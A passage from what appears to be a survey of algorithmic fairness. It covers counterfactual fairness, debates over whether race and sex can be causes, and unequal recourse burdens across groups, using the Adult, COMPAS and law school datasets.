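In the policing example, this method pairs people who have 5 priors with people who have 3, and people who have 7 with people who have 5. The squared distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8, compared with 0 + 16 = 16 for pairing 5 with 5 and 7 with 3. The method's pairing would be right if policing added two priors to every record. With unsquared distances, both pairings add up to 4, so they would tie. Black and colleagues avoid assumptions about causes, but they have to assume a way of measuring distance.

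Black and colleagues illustrate the test with artificial hiring data that contain only hair length and work experience. The model doesn't receive gender, so there is no entry to flip. It rejects some women but hires their male counterparts, who have much more work experience. Black and colleagues say this difference is a place to start investigating, not proof that gender caused the rejections. An employer may have a good reason to ask for experience, unless discrimination kept the women from getting it.

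The number of women who lose by the comparison minus the number who gain measures how far the model departs from demographic parity. The test also identifies which women lose and which gain. The two numbers can be equal and large, in which case the model satisfies parity while disadvantaging some women and favouring others. In the hiring data, the women who gained had much longer hair than those who lost. The test also avoids impossible records, such as the female "husband" that flipping sex produces in the Adult data.

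Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, combine matching with a causal graph. They change one feature at a time, in the order of the arrows, and keep the person's rank. A woman who works longer hours than 60 percent of comparable women receives the hours that exceed those of 60 percent of comparable men. For a single feature the rule is

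$$T(x)=F_1^{-1}\bigl(F_0(x)\bigr)$$

where $F_0(x)$ is the share of the person's own group with a value of at most $x$, and $F_1^{-1}$ turns this share back into a value for the other group. "Comparable" means having the same values of the features that affect hours according to the graph. For the men, these are the values that the woman has after the earlier changes.

Reversing a single arrow in the causal graph can change the counterfactual's score. In a simulation with two features besides the protected attribute, a person scores 18 percent. Their causal counterfactual scores 61 percent if one feature affects the other, and 56 percent if the effect runs the other way.

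Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tried the methods on real data, using logistic regressions with and without the protected attribute. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability when black law students become white, women in the Adult data become men, and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data become white. Fairadapt, an earlier program, also follows an assumed graph.

| Predicted outcome | Protected attribute an input? | Flip | Optimal transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
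|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grade above the median | yes | +0.22 | +0.37 | +0.38 | +0.39 |
| Law school grade above the median | no | 0 | +0.18 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Income above $50,000 | yes | +0.05 | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| Income above $50,000 | no | 0 | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Reoffending within two years | yes | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Reoffending within two years | no | 0 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

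On the Adult data, flipping sex misses most of the change that the other methods find. Removing sex from the model eliminates the flip's effect but lowers the other methods' figures by only four or five percentage points. This fits the earlier finding by Goethals and colleagues that removing sex barely changed a random forest's gap between men and women.

The matching methods agree closely on the law school data, where they had to change only two features. They agree much less on Adult and COMPAS, where they had to change seven. *Adult Dataset*, the online notebook with the code for the income results, uses a sample of 2,000 people, in which 30 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women have high incomes. If the women's new records resembled the men's as a group, the women's average prediction should rise by roughly the 22-point gap. Optimal transport raises it by less and sequential transport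 by more, so part of the disagreement is probably estimation error. Sequential transport, for example, draws each new category, such as an occupation, at random from estimated probabilities.

The graph in the notebook is also disputable. It has an arrow from marital status to education but none in the other direction, although people may well put off marriage to study.

On the COMPAS data, whether being white would have raised or lowered a non-white defendant's predicted risk depends on whether only the race entry changes or the whole record does. When the regression uses race, changing a non-white defendant's entry to white raises the predicted risk by 2 points on average, while replacing the whole record with that of a white counterpart lowers it by 7. Both results can hold for the same model. Among people with otherwise identical entries, the regression gives non-white defendants a slightly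 lower risk, much as the corrected model in the invented example makes a deduction for the heavily policed group. But non-white defendants have other entries that raise their predicted risk, and their white counterparts have fewer of these.

### Whether race can be a cause at all

All the causal methods take for granted that race and sex have effects. Many statisticians deny this. In the theory of experiments associated with Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference

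$$Y_t(u)-Y_c(u)$$

between the outcome for person $u$ with the treatment and the outcome for the same person without it. A patient can take a drug or go without, so the question of what the drug does to that patient makes sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, quotes Holland's argument from 1986 that an attribute doesn't meet this condition. A person can have a different attribute only by changing in some way, and is then "no longer the same unit". Holland and Rubin's slogan is "No causation without manipulation."

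Timing is a further difficulty, because a treatment has to happen at a particular moment and leave the past unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this with the comedian Eddie Murphy, who used white make-up in a 1984 television sketch to see how people would treat him as a white man. Murphy's education, speech and humour all formed while he lived as a black man in America, so he could not be made white at 23 without changing the 23 years before.

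Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive. In their view, "changing race" is shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, whom Kohler-Hausmann cites, similarly describe race as "a bundle of sticks". The policing example supports this reply. A city can move its patrols, and the claim that the extra patrols added two priors to someone's record makes sense whether or not anyone could change that person's race.

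James Greiner and Donald Rubin answer the objection by redefining the unit and the treatment. As Kohler-Hausmann describes their proposal, the unit is the decision-maker, and the treatment is the race that this person perceives, which an experimenter can vary. In audit studies, researchers send employers matching applications with names that suggest different races and compare the replies. The proposal also makes the timing clear, because the treatment occurs when the employer reads the name, without changing the applicant's past.

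A feature flip applies the same idea to a program. An employer who received the same application twice under two names would notice, so researchers have to compare different employers or slightly different applications. With a program, an auditor can run the same file twice and observe both outcomes for the same unit. As in the policing example, however, any effect race had on the file before it reached the decision-maker remains in the file.

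### Race and sex as social positions

Kohler-Hausmann thinks people debating manipulation miss the real problem. To isolate the effect of race, an experimenter must change race and leave the person otherwise identical, which is possible only if race consists of signs such as skin colour or a name. But most scholars hold that race is a social category created by slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, and that the signs matter only because of this history. On that view, changing a sign does not change race. The sign also affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so the two applicants in an audit study are not identical in other respects.

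Courts have framed discrimination in the way Kohler-Hausmann rejects. Pearl's textbook quotes a ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) calls this framing a conceptual error that reduces race to skin type.

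Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. These graphs depend on modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causes from constituents. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and without one of the hydrogen atoms, it is no longer water. Likewise, belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to that belief implies that Catholicism could lose the belief and otherwise stay the same.

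Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path from sex to admission through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the graph treats sex as a bodily trait that exists apart from the choice of department. In their view, the fact that people regard mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in this society, and is what makes the pattern troubling.

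In the Adult data, being male is clearly a constituent of being a husband rather than a cause of it, because it is part of what the word means. The graph in the notebook avoids this difficulty by leaving out the household feature. Other cases are harder to classify. Shorter working hours, for example, could be an effect of being a woman or part of what being a woman involved in America in 1994, and we can't tell which from census records.

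If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, "had you been white" has no definite answer as a statement about someone's life, because there is no agreement on what else should change with race. The objection is weaker against narrower claims, such as that the patrols added two priors. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that one can imagine an individual Catholic who rejects the Pope, or describe one to a decision-maker, but they argue that this leaves the social meaning of Catholicism unchanged. An auditor needs only the individual case to test whether a program reacts to the race entry, though the social meaning matters when judging whether that reaction is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling something discrimination is partly a moral judgement, which no measured effect can supply. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate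 treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race, and that such studies could therefore establish or discredit claims in court.

### Nora and the mortgage

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend these doubts to counterfactual explanations. In their example, Nora applies for a mortgage and learns that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. They ask which theory of race could make this statement meaningful. Racial sceptics believe that races don't exist, so for them there is no race to change. Social constructivists keep the category to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it can vary independently of that purpose. The remaining theory is that races are biological kinds, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

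They also argue that the comparison with a similar world is vague. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, even though a world in which the button failed would be far more like the real one than a world with a holocaust. People with different experience may also disagree about which version of Nora is most like her.

Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness slightly inaccurately. They write that everything else about the person stays the same, but Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. However, Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race, and that question applies directly to counterfactual fairness.

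The argument about similarity is weaker against a flip, because the record specifies what stays the same. It applies more to a search for the nearest counterfactual, where the developer's choice of distance measure decides which record counts as similar. The argument from theories of race assumes that the sentence is about Nora. If the sentence is about an entry in her file, the bank can test it without a theory of race, though it would need one to explain why the result matters.

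Kasirzadeh and Smart would let developers keep using counterfactuals, but ask them to state what they take race to be, why they chose that view, what they hold constant and whom the choice could harm.

### Fair and unfair paths

Some researchers keep the causal graph but allow that race may influence a decision in acceptable ways. For example, Fernandes Machado and colleagues argue that if black mothers in the United States have fewer operations during childbirth because their babies tend to be smaller, the hospital is not necessarily discriminating. They argue that a fair comparison should take the babies' weight into account. A path-specific method therefore changes the mother's race in the graph and follows the effects along every path to the decision except those through the baby's weight.

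This gives a more precise answer than either a flip or a full causal counterfactual. In the policing example, an auditor could count the extra priors as unfair but accept differences that come through some other feature. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that the approach might, in theory, meet Kohler-Hausmann's demand that tests for discrimination recognise racial institutions as people live under them.

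But someone using the method must still decide which paths are fair. Anyone who accepts the path through choice of department will find little discrimination in Berkeley's admissions figures, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard that path as central to the question of discrimination. A path-specific method makes their disagreement with Pearl easier to locate, since both sides can point to the same arrow. It still needs the right graph, and because it isolates single arrows, it depends even more on modularity.

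### What "had you been Caucasian" can mean

Mothilal and colleagues print one explanation for the black woman with 10 priors that changes only her race, to Caucasian. It is true as a statement about the record. A developer could tell her, "Our model would have predicted no new arrest if your file had listed you as Caucasian." This describes the model and requires no view about what race is.

Read as a claim about the defendant's life, the counterfactual means that the model would have made a different prediction about her if she had grown up white. But she might then have had fewer priors or a different charge, or never have come before a court. Mothilal and colleagues provide no causal graph, so their result can't support the claim about her life. With a graph, a researcher could work out what would have happened, but would have to state that the answer depends on the graph and its equations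 being right.

A matching method compares groups, so it can show that a white defendant whose record holds the same place among white defendants as a black defendant's does among black defendants would have received a different prediction. This doesn't establish that the black defendant's race caused the difference. Constructivists would not imagine a white version of her. They could still say that the model gives someone with her file a worse prediction if the file records her as black, and then argue from the history and social meaning of race that this is wrong.

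For the person with 5 priors in the invented example, "had you been white, the model would not have flagged you" is false if only the race entry in the record changes, but true in the causal counterfactual, where the number of priors changes too. A better explanation, which doesn't mention changing race, is "Without the extra patrols in your neighbourhood, you would have had 3 priors, and the model would not have flagged you."

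## Unequal cost of recourse between groups

In the policing example, suppose two people's conduct alone would have given each of them 5 priors. The person in the lightly policed group has 5 priors on file, and the person in the heavily policed group has 7. The model flags anyone with more than 4, so it flags both. But the first person is one prior over the limit, and the second is three over. Comparing decisions misses this difference, so some researchers also compare how much the members of each group would have to change to get a different decision.

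A group's recourse burden is the average size of the change that its rejected members need for a favourable decision. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, put this into a formula. For a rejected person with record $x$, the change needed is the distance to the nearest record that the model $h$ accepts. The burden $B_a$ of group $a$ averages this distance over the group's rejected members $R_a$:

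$$r(x)=\min_{x':\,h(x')=1} d(x,x'),\qquad B_a=\frac{1}{|R_a|}\sum_{x\in R_a} r(x)$$

The gap between two groups is $|B_a-B_b|$.

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity even when rejected members of one group are much further from acceptance than those of another. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 50, and that it approves eight of ten applicants from each group. The rejected members of group A scored 48 and 49, and those of group B scored 20 and 30. Group A's burden, the average number of points its rejected members need to gain, is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5, and group B's is (30 + 20)/2, or 25.

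### Who counts in the average

Two groups can also have equal burdens even though a much larger share of one group needs to make a change. For example, the burden could be 10 points in both groups while the bank rejects 20 percent of one and 60 percent of the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore proposes averaging the cost over the whole group instead of only the rejected. If accepted people count as zero, the averages in this example are 2 and 6 points.

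Averaging over only the rejected applicants can make a stricter rule look more lenient. Suppose the bank raises the threshold to 52 for group B alone, and so rejects two members it had approved, with scores of 50 and 51.

| Threshold for group B | Rejected scores | Average over the rejected | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20, 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 52 | 20, 30, 50, 51 | 14.25 | 5.7 |

The new threshold helps nobody in group B, but it nearly halves the group's burden because the newly rejected people are so close to approval. The average over all ten members correctly rises.

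### Measuring effort by rank

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi raised the underlying concern a few months before Gupta and colleagues, in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019). They argued that a model may make mistakes equally often in two groups while members of the advantaged group find those mistakes much easier to overturn. In the same year, Sharma and colleagues included in CERTIFAI a measure they named burden, which averages the cost of recourse over each protected group.

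Gupta and colleagues use distance as the cost, but Heidari and colleagues use a person's rank within their own group. For a feature where higher values help, the effort of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$\epsilon_s(x,x')=\max\{0,\;Q_s(x')-Q_s(x)\}$$

where $Q_s(x)$ is the share of group $s$ with a value of at most $x$. Suppose 50 percent of men work at most 40 hours a week and 80 percent work at most 50, while for women the shares are 55 and 95 percent. Going from 40 to 50 hours is the same distance for everyone, but the effort is 0.3 for a man and 0.4 for a woman. Heidari and colleagues assume that such differences mostly reflect people's circumstances, so if few members of a group have reached a value, reaching it must be hard for them. The assumption fails when people could easily reach a value but don't want to.

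They applied the measure to models that predict students' grades, and compared how much effort male and female students would need to raise their predicted grade by a given amount. Depending on the amount, the same linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or fair to both. A single figure for the gap can therefore depend on the size of the improvement the researcher chooses.

### Training a model to close the gap

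Gupta and colleagues change the model to reduce the gap between groups. They considered keeping the model as it is and choosing explanations that require equally large changes from both groups, but rejected this because anyone could ignore such an explanation and make a smaller change that also works.

Their main method is for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. It adds a penalty for the gap to the training objective. The penalty depends on whom the model rejects, which changes as the boundary moves, so they train repeatedly and use the rejections from each round in the next. For other models, they estimate each person's distance from the boundary with simple local approximations. They then retrain with less weight on rejected people who are far from it, which tends to pull the boundary towards those people.

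One test compared men with women using 1,000 COMPAS records. The table shows how much the gap shrank on average.

| Model | Reduction on training data | Reduction on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, linear | 84% | 16% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 99% | 23% |
| Random forest | 59% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 29% | 52% |
| AdaBoost | 49% | 56% |

The support vector machines almost closed the gap for people in the training data but not for new people. With 402 features and only 800 training records, they could easily satisfy the penalty by fitting chance patterns. Their accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent, while reweighting lowered it by up to about 7 percent on these data.

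The distances in this test also include changes that nobody can make. Gupta and colleagues set the cost of every feature to 1 and left out limits on which changes are possible, because they wanted to compare groups rather than advise individuals. On the COMPAS data, their method can bring rejected men and women equally close to the boundary even if neither group can make the changes needed to cross it.

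The direction of the advice can also change over time. In a simulated run of the method in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), rejected people first needed to raise one of the simulation's two features. Fifteen steps later, they needed to lower both.

### When one change brings others with it

A distance treats the features as independent of each other, but a higher income usually also raises a person's savings. Because of such effects, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, measure the cost of recourse with a causal model:

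$$r^{\text{causal}}(v)=\min_{\theta}\ c(\theta;v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(v_\theta)=1$$

Here $\theta$ is an action, $c$ is its cost to a person with record $v$, and $v_\theta$ is the record after the action and all its effects.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 60,000 dollars. Two applicants from different groups each earn 40,000 and have saved 5,000, so both are 15,000 short. Members of the first applicant's group save half of any extra income, but members of the second's save only a quarter because they pay higher rents. The first applicant needs to earn 10,000 more, which adds 5,000 in savings, while the second needs to earn 12,000 more, which adds 3,000. The cost of recourse, measured as the extra income needed, is therefore 2,000 dollars higher for the second applicant, even though both start equally far from approval.

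The gap between groups is again the difference in average cost. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also define a gap for individuals, which compares a person's cost with what it would have been in another group. This individual gap can exist even when the group averages are equal. Suppose half of each group has a qualification that the model requires, but everyone who has it would have lacked it in the other group, and everyone who lacks it would have had it. The groups have the same average cost, but every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

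Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's prediction would have been the same in another group, but it doesn't ensure equal recourse either. In an example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a bank issues credit cards to everyone with an above-average income. The average is the same in two groups, but incomes in one group vary twice as much. Moving a person to the other group would double or halve their distance from the average but leave them on the same side of it, so the decision would stay the same. A rejected person who is 2 units short in the group with more varied incomes would have been 1 unit short in the other. With the normal distributions in the example, the burdens are about 1.6 and 0.8. The example works only if the model gives just a yes or no, because a probability would usually shift as the distance changed.

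This gap disappears if effort is measured by how far a person has to move in rank within their group. The average income is also the median in both groups, so someone at the 25th percentile has to reach the 50th in either one. Whether recourse is unequal here depends on whether an extra dollar is equally hard to earn in both groups.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is fair to individuals if the model uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, and if the available actions and their costs don't depend on the group. In one of their simulations, restricting the features this way lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 86.7 to 65.3 percent. Adding the background factors behind the removed features restored the accuracy and the individual gap was zero, but the gap in average cost between the groups was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the original model.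 Real data also don't contain those factors. On the same simulated data, the support vector machine method of Gupta and colleagues nearly closed the gap in distance, but its accuracy was 68.1 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for an ordinary support vector machine.

### The Adult case study

Von Kügelgen and colleagues then applied the causal measure to the Adult data. They divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (American or not), and took ten rejected people from each. The model, a logistic regression that did not use these three attributes, was right 78.4 percent of the time. That is not much better than always predicting a low income, which is right roughly 76 percent of the time. Education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours could change, but marital status could not.

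The difference in distance was largest between older American men and older non-American women. The difference in causal cost was largest between older American women and older non-American women, at 33.3. The largest individual gap, 61.5, was for an older non-American woman who worked in sales without pay. The table compares her with three of her causal counterfactuals, in which the hours are estimates.

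| Person | Weekly hours | Cheapest change found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-American woman (actual record) | 25 | 92-hour week | 67.0 |
| Non-American man | 30.3 | 92-hour week, self-employment | 61.7 |
| American woman | 28.8 | professional degree, private employer | 6.4 |
| American man | 36.2 | professional degree, private employer | 5.5 |

Nationality accounts for nearly all of the difference between these four groups, and sex for very little. The size of the gap also depends on the units. A 92-hour week has a cost almost exactly equal to the number of hours added, such as 92 − 25 = 67, while a professional degree has a cost of about 6, so the calculation treats years of study as equal to about six more hours of work a week. The results show that Americans and non-Americans need different changes to alter the model's prediction, but the figures 33.3 and 61.5 are a poor measure of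 how much harder one group's changes are than the other's. The averages are also uncertain because each group has only ten people.

### The same change tried on men and women

Averages can mislead within a group as well. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, imagine a model that rejects ten employees for promotion, five from each of two races. The burden is 2 for one race and 2.2 for the other, but the higher figure is due to one employee who needs a change of 6. If changes above 2 are unrealistic, the other four employees in that group can still reach a promotion, compared with three of the five in the group with the lower burden.

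Kavouras and colleagues' auditing tool, FACTS, can avoid adding up costs. It applies the same change $a$ to everyone in a subgroup $G$ and counts how often the change works:

$$\text{eff}(a,G)=\frac{|\{x\in G: h(a(x))=1\}|}{|G|}$$

The tool forms subgroups from combinations of features that are common among both rejected men and rejected women. It takes the changes to test from combinations that are common among accepted people.

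FACTS audited a logistic regression on the Adult data. Among married people who worked full time in clerical jobs, changing to overtime work in an executive or managerial job reversed the prediction for 72 percent of the men. FACTS reported no recourse for the women in this subgroup.

The women may still have had a way to get a favourable prediction. FACTS looked for changes that work for at least 70 percent of a subgroup, so it would not have reported one that worked for 69 percent of the women. It also tests only changes to the features that define the subgroup, here hours, marital status and occupation. A narrower subgroup also specified race and private employment, so FACTS could change the type of employer too. Self-employment combined with overtime in an executive or managerial job then worked for about 75 percent of the women. The men still had six more changes that met the 70 percent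 requirement.

Some subgroups showed the opposite pattern. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and lived outside a family, getting married worked for 70.5 percent of the women, while no change worked for as many as 70 percent of the men. FACTS gave this subgroup an infinite unfairness score and ranked it first. Another of its measures compares the shares of men and women whom the tested changes help. On that measure, the difference was 11 percentage points and the subgroup ranked 2,950th. The result also reflects the model's use of marital status more than what men and women could do.

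FACTS assumes that a given change has the same cost for everyone in a subgroup. If employers promote women to managerial jobs less readily than men, moving into such a job is harder for women, even if it leads to a favourable prediction equally often for both.

### Fewer priors in the COMPAS scores

For COMPAS, a change that affects groups unequally is evidence about the scores rather than about recourse. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) covers the commercial tool's own scores instead of a model trained for the study. Its system, LEWIS, uses past records and an assumed causal diagram to estimate the probability that a decision would have changed if a feature had been different. By LEWIS's estimates, fewer prior or juvenile crimes would have helped white defendants more than black defendants, and additional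 crimes would have hurt black defendants more.

Galhotra and colleagues take this to confirm that the scores are biased. But the tool does not use race, so the difference must come from other features. Black defendants may be further from a low score, just as they were further from the threshold in Goethals and colleagues' COMPAS model. Galhotra and colleagues did not analyse recourse on the COMPAS data because defendants cannot remove priors.

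### Whether the model or the generator causes the gap

Generators can return different changes for the same person and model, so the choice of generator can widen or narrow the gap. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared the two influences on five datasets: Adult, German Credit, Taiwan Credit, Give Me Credit and a set of home equity loans. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each and used three generators:

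- What-If returns the nearest real record with a favourable prediction.
- NICE also starts from real records, but copies their values into the person's record one feature at a time so that fewer features change.
- MOC evolves new records and balances several aims, including closeness and few changes. Cavus and Yardimci used the closest record that it found.

The researchers held the protected attribute fixed and generated 3,357 explanations for rejected people. Each combination of dataset, model and generator included up to 50 people per group, with an average of about 37. The German Credit test data contained only 14 rejected people in the disadvantaged group and 22 in the other.

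They measured distance, the number of changed features, and how far past the threshold each suggested record went. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of differences at least as large as those observed if the model classes, or the generators, did not really differ.

| What the gap measures | Between model classes | Between generators |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.058 | 0.014 |
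| Number of features changed | 0.836 | 0.074 |
| Margin past the threshold | 0.289 | 0.004 |

The choice of counterfactual generator affected the gap between groups more than the model class did. What-If placed the largest extra burden on disadvantaged groups, while MOC had almost no gap in distance or in the number of features changed. A likely reason is that What-If has to find a similar person in the data with a favorable prediction, and a disadvantaged group may have few such people, whereas MOC can create a suitable record.

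Cavus and Yardimci go too far in concluding that the model class does not drive the gap. For distance, the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a test on five datasets can easily miss a real difference. On Taiwan Credit, the gap in the number of changed features was 0.78 for logistic regression and 0.15 for gradient boosting.

Their definition of the gap also exaggerates small differences. They count a gap only when the disadvantaged group has to change more, and otherwise record zero. If two groups have the same true burden, small samples will still show differences by chance, and the definition counts only those that put the disadvantaged group behind. The average gap is then above zero even without any real disadvantage, particularly for a dataset as small as German Credit.

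### Evening out the predictions

Cavus and Yardimci also tested three ways of changing the training data to make predictions fairer. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of group and outcome. Uniform resampling repeats records from underrepresented groups, and preferential resampling repeats or removes records near the decision boundary. The table shows the results for Adult as ranges over the three models. A ratio of 1 means women and men receive favourable predictions at the same rate.

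| Training data | Women's rate divided by men's | Same ratio among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.32–0.33 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Reweighting | 0.56–0.63 | 1.25–1.31 |
| Uniform resampling | 0.48–0.60 | 1.09–1.29 |
| Preferential resampling | 0.92–1.12 | 1.61–1.77 |

Making predictions more equal did not reliably make recourse more equal. Averaged over the five datasets, the gap in distance rose from 0.0076 with unchanged data to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. These gaps are small on a distance scale of 0 to 1, but the differences between the methods are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016).

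Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting moves the boundary into regions with few records from the disadvantaged group. The change in who remains rejected may also contribute, because a model that accepts more women accepts those closest to the threshold, and the women still rejected may be further from it on average.

Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling because it best combined fair predictions with fair recourse. Their evidence for the recourse part is weak. Resampling reduced the average gap in the margin past the threshold from 0.200 to 0.0925, but differences this large between the methods could easily arise by chance (p = 0.58), and the margin doesn't measure effort. On Adult, resampling also gave high-income women a favourable prediction 1.61 to 1.77 times as often as high-income men, far outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Cavus and Yardimci treat as acceptable.

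Perello and colleagues try to isolate the part of the gap that the generator adds. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), they count only the extra cost that arises when the generator must return changes that are plausible and involve few features.

### Giving both groups equally good explanations

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the generator. Its program learns by trial and error to produce up to five changes that work for as many people as possible and equally often in both groups. In the individual version, each person picks the nearest change that works for them. One group version looks for a single change that works for at least 75 percent of people in both groups, and another gives both groups the same number of widely effective changes. A hybrid version combines individual choice with an equal number of options.

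A comparison of racial groups on the Adult data let capital gains, weekly hours and education change. The model had already been trained to make fairer predictions. In every version, 97 to 100 percent of each group could get a favourable prediction, and the groups differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The average distances were also nearly equal.

However, equal success rates are easy to achieve when almost everyone succeeds. DiCE also found a working change for everyone on Adult, although its designers did not aim for equality between groups. Letting capital gains change freely probably helped, since a large gain is strong evidence of a high income, but few people can decide to have one.

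Requiring a single change to suit everybody also made the changes larger. On Adult, the average distance was 0.19 with a shared change, but as low as 0.025 when people could choose individually. Gupta and colleagues' objection also applies here. The generator does not alter the model, so if members of one group are closer to the boundary, they can still make a smaller change than the one generated.

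### Whether a gap is unfair

A reliable difference in distance between groups reflects a difference in effort only if the same change is equally hard for everyone. People with the same record may differ in what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) simulates this with partly artificial loan data, giving a more favourable set of personal constraints to 90 percent of white applicants and 5 percent of non-white applicants. Non-white women then received recommendations that were less plausible and had a higher recourse cost than those for other applicants, because the constraints added to an existing difference between women and men. Comparing groups as if everyone had the same options would miss this.

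A gap can also arise unintentionally. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, trace how imbalanced training data leads to unequal recourse. A lender could defend the result by arguing that an applicant 30 points short of the threshold is a greater risk than one 2 points short, regardless of group. On the Adult data, even an accurate model might place rejected women further from the threshold because they earn less.

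Gupta and colleagues reject the objection that equal recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged groups, because the objection assumes that the bar was set correctly. Their reply is strongest when the records reflect unequal treatment. If extra patrols add two priors to someone's record, the extra distance to a favourable decision reflects policing rather than conduct. If the person instead committed two more offences, a court has a reason to count them. The gap is the same size in both cases, so deciding whether it is unfair requires knowing how the records came about.

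When the records are accurate but people's circumstances are unequal, changing the model may be the wrong remedy. In the credit card example by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the bank could completely equalize recourse only by approving everyone or no one. The researchers instead propose subsidizing the group with more varied incomes. If everyone in that group who is more than 1.5 units below the threshold receives 1.5 units, the gap between groups falls from about 0.8 to about 0.1, and the bank still approves the same people.

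## Advice that misleads, and whom it harms

Even when a group's recourse burden is small, making the suggested change may improve only its members' predictions. Suppose a model trained on the Adult data gives single women a lower chance of a high income than married women, because married people in the data tend to have higher incomes. If a single woman reads the counterfactual "if you had been married" as advice and marries, her prediction improves, but her employer has no reason to pay her more.

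According to Galhotra and colleagues, the Adult data records household income for married people. If so, marrying a high earner could raise a woman's recorded income above $50,000, and the prediction of higher income would be correct even though her own pay had not changed.

Working longer hours may not raise a person's pay as much as a model predicts. LEWIS, a system built by Galhotra and colleagues, found that one person with a low predicted income would get a high prediction by working more than 42 hours a week. If that person earned $30,000 a year working 40 hours a week, working 43 hours at the same hourly rate would bring in $32,250. The model would then wrongly predict an income above $50,000.

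*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", a change in the prediction, from "improvement", a change in the real outcome. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they are not infected. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious as before. A model can predict well from symptoms as long as nobody changes them to influence it, so its accuracy on past records doesn't show what will happen when people follow advice.

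### Causal recourse

Advice can also fail earlier, because acting on one feature changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, try to solve this by searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest record. Von Kügelgen and colleagues later used this approach, called causal recourse, to compare the effort required of different groups.

In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank scores 200,000. In the example, people save 30 percent of their salary, so a raise also increases their balance.

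| Change | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Higher salary, balance held fixed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher balance, salary held fixed | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher salary, with its effect on savings | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

An ordinary counterfactual explanation would ask for a raise of 25,000 dollars, although 10,000 is enough. To work out the consequences of an action, Karimi and colleagues use the rule

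$$x_i'=\begin{cases}x_i+\delta_i & \text{if the person acts on feature } i\\ x_i+f_i(\text{causes after})-f_i(\text{causes before}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

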